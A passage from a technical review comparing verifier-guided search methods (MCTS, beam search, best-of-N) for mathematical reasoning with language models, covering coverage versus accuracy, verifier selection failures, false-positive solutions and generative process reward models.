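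Wu and colleagues also ran MCTS with settings that let it finish few solutions. Each expansion after the first added only two possible next steps. A ten-step solution needs about ten expansions, so the smallest budget, 32 expansions, allowed only about three complete solutions that didn't share steps. Wu and colleagues suggest that MCTS did poorly because rollouts used too much compute, but their appendix describes the PRM scoring each new step directly, without continuing to a final answer. Unfinished solutions, which they mention elsewhere, seem a better explanation. In Kim and colleagues' version of MCTS, every visit ends in a complete solution.

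Early stopping makes MCTS look even better when compute is averaged over many problems. If a search finds a path above the threshold on its second visit, it skips the other ten visits. Beam search gains less from stopping early because it has already spent compute on the other paths by the time one is complete.

Finally, the ranking can depend on whether a study measures generated text or time. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran MCTS, beam search, best-of-N and a plain vote on the same mathematics problems and plotted accuracy against both. They trained their PRMs on step labels that several language models had agreed on. At equal numbers of generated solutions, MCTS was the most accurate, followed by beam search, best-of-N and the plain vote. At equal running time, best-of-N led when time was short, and MCTS overtook it when the methods had longer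 to run. The plain vote was again last, and beam search needed more time than MCTS to reach similar accuracy.

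## Experiments on why guided search stops improving

A hypothetical example shows how a verifier can raise coverage at small budgets and lower it at large ones. Suppose an independent reasoning path solves each problem in a benchmark with probability 0.1. A verifier-guided search raises this probability to 0.5 on 70% of the problems. On the other 30%, the verifier scores every good beginning too low, so the search discards them all and never produces a correct path.

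| Finished paths | Coverage, independent sampling | Coverage, guided search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 35% |
| 8 | 57% | 70% |
| 32 | 97% | 70% |

Independent sampling becomes more accurate than guided search at the twelfth path. By then, guided search has solved almost every problem it will ever solve, and more paths don't help with the remaining problems because the verifier keeps making the same mistake.

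### Coverage curves that cross

Yu, Li and Wang (2025) found similar curves on GSM8K and MATH-500 in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. They used Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as generators, fine-tuned on each benchmark's training problems. They compared independent sampling with beam search under two kinds of verifier, a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd step labels and a value model trained only on whether complete solutions ended in the right answer.

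On GSM8K, PRM-guided search led independent sampling by more than 20 points with one finished path, but it was behind at 16 paths and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH-500, it trailed by nearly 30 points at 32 paths. Search with the value model ended about 10 points behind independent sampling on GSM8K and about 20 points behind on MATH-500, where independent sampling overtook it at four paths.

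The next table gives the lead of guided search in points of coverage, by MATH difficulty level, with DeepSeekMath as the generator.

| Verifier and finished paths | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1 path | 11.6 | 23.0 | 21.3 | 17.7 | 7.0 |
| Value model, 32 paths | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| PRM, 1 path | 8.5 | 18.9 | 12.1 | 13.5 | 2.5 |
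| PRM, 32 paths | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

Yu and colleagues found that at 32 paths, guided search falls furthest behind independent sampling on the harder problems. Snell and colleagues found nearly the reverse: beam search fell behind on easy problems but stayed ahead on medium-difficulty ones. However, Snell and colleagues measured the accuracy of a weighted vote, while Yu and colleagues measured coverage. On a hard problem, independent sampling may produce one correct path in 32, which counts in full toward coverage but will rarely win a vote.

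The coverage curves can therefore cross without the accuracy curves crossing. In the invented example, half of the searched paths are right on 70% of the problems, so a vote over many of them would be right on about 70%. Only a tenth of the independent paths are right, so a vote over them succeeds only where the wrong answers are widely scattered. The search could be more accurate at every budget, even though its coverage eventually falls below that of independent sampling.

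By contrast, the way Yu and colleagues counted the budget favors the search. They matched the methods by finished paths, but the beam search generated eight candidate steps for each step it kept, so one searched path takes roughly as much generation as eight independent ones. In the invented example, that means comparing 35% for the search with 57% for independent sampling, and the search never leads. Part or all of the 20-point lead on GSM8K might likewise disappear at equal numbers of tokens.

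They also tested verifiers on unfamiliar problems by leaving one MATH level out of training and evaluating on that level. With the value model, the deficit at 32 paths grew from 19.3 to 25.8 points on Level 4 and from 23.9 to 32.8 on Level 5. With the PRM, the deficit was already about 40 points and grew by only one or two.

### Where the good paths go

A search can fail because the generator never writes a good step or because the verifier discards the good ones. To tell these apart, Yu and colleagues examined searches that generated 64 candidates per round and kept eight. They had the generator finish each partial path 16 times on MATH, or four times on GSM8K, and counted the path as valid if any of these rollouts reached the right answer. They classified a failed search as a selection failure if, at some step, the candidates included valid paths but the verifier kept none of them.

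Selection caused 77% to 89% of the failures across both generators, both benchmarks and the two held-out levels. These figures cover only search guided by the value model. The researchers expected PRM-guided search to behave similarly but did not measure it.

This definition of a valid path is as lenient as a hard label, which may inflate the share of selection failures. With 16 rollouts, a partial path from which the model succeeds only 5% of the time has a 56% chance of counting as valid, even though a good verifier could drop it in favor of better paths.

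A second experiment covered only the first step, with up to 256 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, more problems had at least one valid candidate, but the verifier's success at keeping a valid one improved only slightly, levelled off or fell. Keeping more candidates narrowed the gap to a perfect verifier, but the gap was still large when 16 were kept. In the full searches, failures were most common at steps where few of the candidates were valid.

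### Why more candidates can make selection worse

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyze this problem mathematically. They treat each verifier score as the true value of a partial path plus a systematic bias and random noise. A search that keeps only the top-scoring candidate goes wrong whenever one bad candidate outscores all the good ones. For any cutoff $\lambda$, the probability of this is at least

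$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\right)^{N^{+}}\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Gamma+\lambda}{\sigma}\right)^{N^{-}}\right].$$

Here $N^{+}$ and $N^{-}$ are the numbers of good and bad candidates, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, and $\Gamma$ is the largest lead any good candidate has over any bad one before noise is added. $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The first factor is the chance that every good candidate stays under the cutoff, and the second is the chance that at least one bad candidate exceeds it. The second factor grows with the number of bad candidates.

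Random noise in the scores doesn't by itself explain why extra candidates hurt in the experiments on the first step, where the same generator wrote all the candidates. Suppose good candidates score higher than bad ones on average by one standard deviation of the noise. With one good candidate among eight, a bad one gets the top score about 61% of the time. With still only one good candidate among 64, this rises to about 89%. But a generator that writes one good step in eight would write about eight in 64, and the rate would then fall to about 43%.

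Systematic verifier errors better explain why guided search stops improving. If 2% of candidates contain a mistake that the verifier consistently scores above any good step, at least one such candidate appears in 15% of sets of eight and 73% of sets of 64. Snell and colleagues' searches turned up repetitive and very short solutions, which were probably mistakes of this kind.

The losses also compound with depth, because beam search can't return to a path it has dropped. If each round has a 5% chance of discarding every good path, at least one good path remains after ten rounds 60% of the time, and after twenty rounds 36% of the time.

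### One model and one verifier on 23 benchmarks

In October 2025, Cinquin and colleagues compared the accuracy of the chosen answers on 23 benchmarks, from grade-school problems to AIME. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and the 7-billion-parameter PRM that its developers trained to go with it. The table gives mean accuracy and the number of generated tokens relative to eight independent paths.

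| Method | Mean accuracy | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vote over 8 paths | 71.4% | 1 |
| Best-of-8, by the score of the last step | 72.7% | 1 |
| One path, keeping the best of 6 candidates at each step | 71.6% | 0.7 |
| Best beam search | 71.9% | 2.6 |
| MCTS | 71.2% | 10.9 |
| Coverage of 8 paths | 79.8% | 1 |

MCTS generated about eleven times as many tokens as best-of-8 and was no more accurate. One benchmark, the science part of the multiple-choice test MMLU, lowered its average. MCTS scored 31.7% there, against 74.0% for best-of-8. Without that benchmark, MCTS averages 73.0% and best-of-8 72.6%, a gain of only 0.4 percentage points for the extra compute.

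On the hardest problems, the 60 from AIME 2024 and 2025, MCTS solved 15 and best-of-8 solved 9. At least one of eight independent paths was correct on only 13 of the 60, so MCTS solved at least two problems that no selection rule could have solved from those paths. But a system could have sampled almost 90 independent paths with the tokens MCTS generated, and those would probably have included correct answers to more problems too.

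To see where the PRM went wrong, Cinquin and colleagues measured the correlation between its scores and the correctness of the final answer. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0 would mean that they don't help to tell them apart. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier.

Some of this drop is unavoidable because a good beginning can still end in a mistake, so even a perfect estimate of a partial path's value would predict the final answer less well early on. Comparing the search methods gives stronger evidence that the early scores are misleading. When the search that keeps one path chose among 20 candidates per step instead of six, it used more than three times as many tokens, and its accuracy fell from 71.6% to 71.2%. MCTS, which scored only finished paths, had the best average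 rank of the tree searches.

The correlation was also generally higher on GSM8K and MATH, which supplied the PRM's training problems, than on the other benchmarks. For the last-step score, it was 0.71 on MATH, 0.56 on GSM8K, and 0.14 on a set of Chinese middle-school problems. One exception was AIME 2024, which the PRM had not seen in training. Its correlation was 0.62, higher than GSM8K's.

This test refutes the claim that guided search always beats best-of-N, and its verifier was among the best of its size. But with only one generator and one verifier, it can't show that search fails in general. The generator already solved 88% of MATH with best-of-8, and Liu and colleagues found that search helps weak generators most. The study also tested independent sampling only with eight paths, so it doesn't show whether the methods' accuracy curves would cross at other budgets. Its significance test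 counts each benchmark once, including small ones where a single problem is worth seven points, and could easily miss a difference of a point or two.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check each step of solutions with the right final answer for errors. They call a right answer with faulty reasoning a false positive.

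One problem asks for the largest value of $|a|+|b|+|c|$ when $ax^2+bx+c$ stays between −1 and 1 for all $x$ from 0 to 1. A model simply assumed values for the expression at three points and got 17, which is correct. In another case, a model listed the steps it would take to solve an AIME problem, carried out none of them and still gave the correct answer.

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes the same faults in Qwen3-4B, a newer model, after training that rewarded it for final answers. Some errors don't affect the result, as when the model finds $x=-5$ instead of 5 but the question asks for $|x|$. In what the paper calls miracle steps, the right value appears without derivation after several confused lines.

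False positives affect voting and search in much the same way. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested best-of-N and weighted voting on 90 AIME problems with models of about 70 billion parameters, and MCTS and diverse verifier tree search on 100 MATH problems with smaller models. Accuracy generally rose with the number of paths under both automatic and human grading, but human-graded accuracy stayed lower throughout. False positives were more common on harder benchmarks, and more common for general models than for models trained on mathematics.

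Coverage is the most inflated measure, because a problem counts as solved if even one path reaches the right answer by luck. In the AIME experiments, automatic grading put coverage far above best-of-N accuracy, but human grading lowered coverage much more, narrowing the gap. A perfect verifier would therefore gain less than the automatic coverage curve suggests. Measuring against coverage also makes a verifier look mistaken when it rightly rejects a lucky path. Yu and colleagues graded only final answers, so some of independent sampling's lead at 32 paths may come from lucky paths.

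Guessing can also inflate the coverage that Cinquin and colleagues report. Eight random guesses on a four-option question include the right answer 90% of the time. Three multiple-choice benchmarks account for about a third of the total gap between coverage and best-of-8. On MATH, where answers are open-ended, the gap was only 4.1 points.

The human checks covered a few hundred solutions from models that don't reason at length, so the rates may differ for current reasoning models. Replacing the human readers with models would have been difficult, because GPT-4o and two open models of about 70 billion parameters all did poorly at finding the false positives.

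### Relying less on the verifier

A system can limit the damage from a bad verifier by relying on it less. In the invented example, using search for half of the paths and independent sampling for the other half gives 77% coverage with eight paths, more than either method alone. With 32 paths, this split gives 94%, close to the 97% from independent sampling alone.

Yu and colleagues tried two changes to the selection step. In the first, the search picks candidates at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be picked. As in token sampling, a higher temperature weakens the influence of the scores. In the second, the generator finishes each candidate once, and the verifier scores the finished path. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the share of selection steps that kept at least one valid path, compared with keeping the eight highest-scoring candidates.

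| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH | Level 4, held out | Level 5, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, temperature 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 8.7 | 5.3 |
| Random, temperature 1 | 2.0 | 5.4 | 11.8 | 10.3 |
| Random, temperature 10 | 1.6 | 6.1 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Score of the finished path | 1.8 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 2.5 |

At a temperature of 10, the scores have almost no influence. If they lie between 0 and 1, the best candidate is at most 11% more likely to be picked than the worst. This nearly random selection still beat the value model's ranking, especially on held-out problems. That is not very surprising, because the measure favors variety. If six of 64 candidates are valid, a random eight will include at least one valid candidate 57% of the time.

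These gains apply to single selection steps. Yu and colleagues did not rerun whole searches with the new rules, so they don't show how much coverage or accuracy would improve. Random selection would also use much of the budget on poor paths.

Joo and Klabjan tested a less drastic change in complete searches. Their method keeps the $m$ partial paths that maximize

$$\sum_i q_i s_i - B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} q_i q_j K_{ij}},$$

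where $q_i$ is 1 for a path the search keeps and 0 otherwise, $s_i$ is its PRM score, and $K_{ij}$ measures how similar two paths are, from 0 to 1. The constant $B$ reflects how wrong the verifier might be. The penalty is larger for similar paths because the verifier is likely to misjudge them in the same way.

For example, suppose a search must keep two of three paths and $B$ is 0.5. The first scores 0.90, the second is a near copy that scores 0.88, and the third is quite different and scores 0.70. Keeping the two near copies gives $1.78 - 0.5 \times 2 = 0.78$. Keeping the first and third gives $1.60 - 0.5 \times 1.41 = 0.89$, so the method keeps that pair, whereas ordinary beam search would keep the two near copies.

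This experiment compares the methods on MATH-500 with a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM. Unlike the coverage experiments, it gives every method the same number of candidates at each step.

| Generator and paths | Best-of-N | PRM beam search | Beam search with the similarity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 16 | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 64 | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 16 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
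| Phi-3.5-mini, 64 | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

The penalty added between 0.6 and 4.4 points to the accuracy of beam search. Joo and Klabjan report an average relative improvement of 17–35%, but that comes mostly from AIME, where accuracy doubled from 4.4% to 8.9%, a gain of little more than one problem in 30. In the table, beam search also does not appear to fall further behind as the budget grows. Between 16 and 64 paths, it caught up with best-of-N or passed it, which also suggests that accuracy curves need not cross where coverage curves do.

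Another option is to let the search undo its choices. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves that a sampling method with backtracking can limit how much a verifier's errors grow over a long solution. The proof relies on assumptions about the verifier, and the paper does not establish when ordinary training satisfies them.

### Verifiers that write out their reasoning

Better step scores would help every method that uses them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, trained a generative verifier that judges each step separately. The verifier writes and runs a short program to check the step, then answers yes or no. The step's score is the probability the verifier gives to "yes".

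They measured verifiers on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution. Its F1 score, out of 100, is higher when a model finds more errors and flags fewer correct solutions. The table shows results for GSM8K, the easiest part; Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems; and the average over all four parts.

| Verifier | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
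| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork PRM, 1.5B | 59.0 | 19.2 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math PRM, 7B | 82.4 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math PRM, 72B | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| GenPRM 7B without written reasoning | 63.9 | 55.9 | 60.0 |
| GenPRM 7B, one check per step | 78.7 | 69.8 | 75.2 |
| GenPRM 7B, eight checks per step | 81.0 | 76.8 | 80.5 |

Most of GenPRM's advantage comes from written reasoning, since the same model trained on the same data without it scored 15 points lower. Averaging eight checks helped most on the hard problems, where ordinary verifiers lose the most accuracy.

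Yu and colleagues trained their PRMs on Math-Shepherd data, and Joo and Klabjan used the small Skywork model. According to the table, both kinds of verifier are poor at finding errors. Cinquin and colleagues used the much better 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM and still found no overall gain from search, so a better verifier may not be enough on its own.

Zhao and colleagues also had GenPRM write criticisms that the generator used to revise its solutions, which doesn't require the verifier to discard any path. After three rounds, Gemma-3-12B's average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 48.9% to 55.4%, compared with 50.8% when it criticized its own work. Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 42.4% to 47.5%, but fell to 41.4% with its own criticism.

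In the conference version of the paper, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) plot accuracy against tokens on the AMC competition problems. As in the other equal-budget tests of written verification, a plain vote was more accurate at small budgets, but GenPRM overtook it at large ones. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) describes another way to use more compute on a check, by making the verifier reason longer before it gives a score.

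GenPRM's published tests cover best-of-N and revision but not tree search, so they don't show whether its better step scores would raise the accuracy at which guided search levels off.
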